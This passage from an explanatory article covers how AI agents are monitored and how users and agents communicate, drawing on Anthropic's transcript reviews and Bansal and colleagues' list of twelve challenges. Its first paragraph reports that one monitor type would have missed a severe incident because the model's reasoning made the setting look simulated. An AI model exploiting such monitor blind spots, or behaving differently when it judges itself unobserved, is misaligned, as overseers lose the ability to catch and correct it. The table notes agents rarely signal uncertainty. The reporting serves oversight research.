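Such failures appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, and it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But software selected the transcripts for closer review, and the same false premise can mislead it too. One type of monitor Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning made the setting look simulated. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

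People can check only a tiny part of what agents do at this scale. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, automatic monitoring of the company's own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers.

### What users and agents need to tell each other

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues drew on their experience of building agents to identify twelve challenges, which include several of these problems. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent, and five concern what the agent must convey to the user. The last column below is a judgement based on the records of use since then.

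| What has to be communicated | What later use shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| User: the goal | People make most planning decisions but often have to correct the result | Partly |
| User: preferences and limits | Instruction files can hold them, but records of use don't show whether agents comply | Unclear |
| User: what to do differently next time | Users give frequent corrections, with no count of how many last | Unclear |
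| Agent: what it can do | Unaided success varies from 25% to 79% between types of task | Poorly |
| Agent: what it is about to do | Claude Code asks for approval by default | Yes, if people read the requests |
| Agent: what it is doing | People can follow the work and interrupt it | Mostly, for code |
| Agent: side effects | Vulnerabilities get into code that users accept | Poorly |
| Agent: whether it achieved the goal | Tests help, but agents rarely signal uncertainty | Partly |

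The other four challenges apply in both directions. One is helping users verify what an agent has done. Programmers have an advantage because they can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects people to give up step-by-step approval more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Bansal and colleagues describe an agent that responds to the same request with a different style of chart each time. This inconsistency is hard to measure from ordinary logs, because people seldom give an agent the same task twice under the same conditions.

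The third is to choose which past interactions an agent should take into account. ChatGPT already let users see and delete the facts it had stored about them when Bansal and colleagues wrote their list. They recommend also showing users the preferences an agent has inferred, since users can't correct an assumption they don't know about.

The remaining challenge is how much detail to communicate. Bansal and colleagues warn against agents that ask users to clarify preferences they have already stated. Claude Code's default settings produce so many requests for permission that people stop reading them. Yet in the SWE-chat sessions the agent rarely asked what its user meant, and users had to correct it afterwards.
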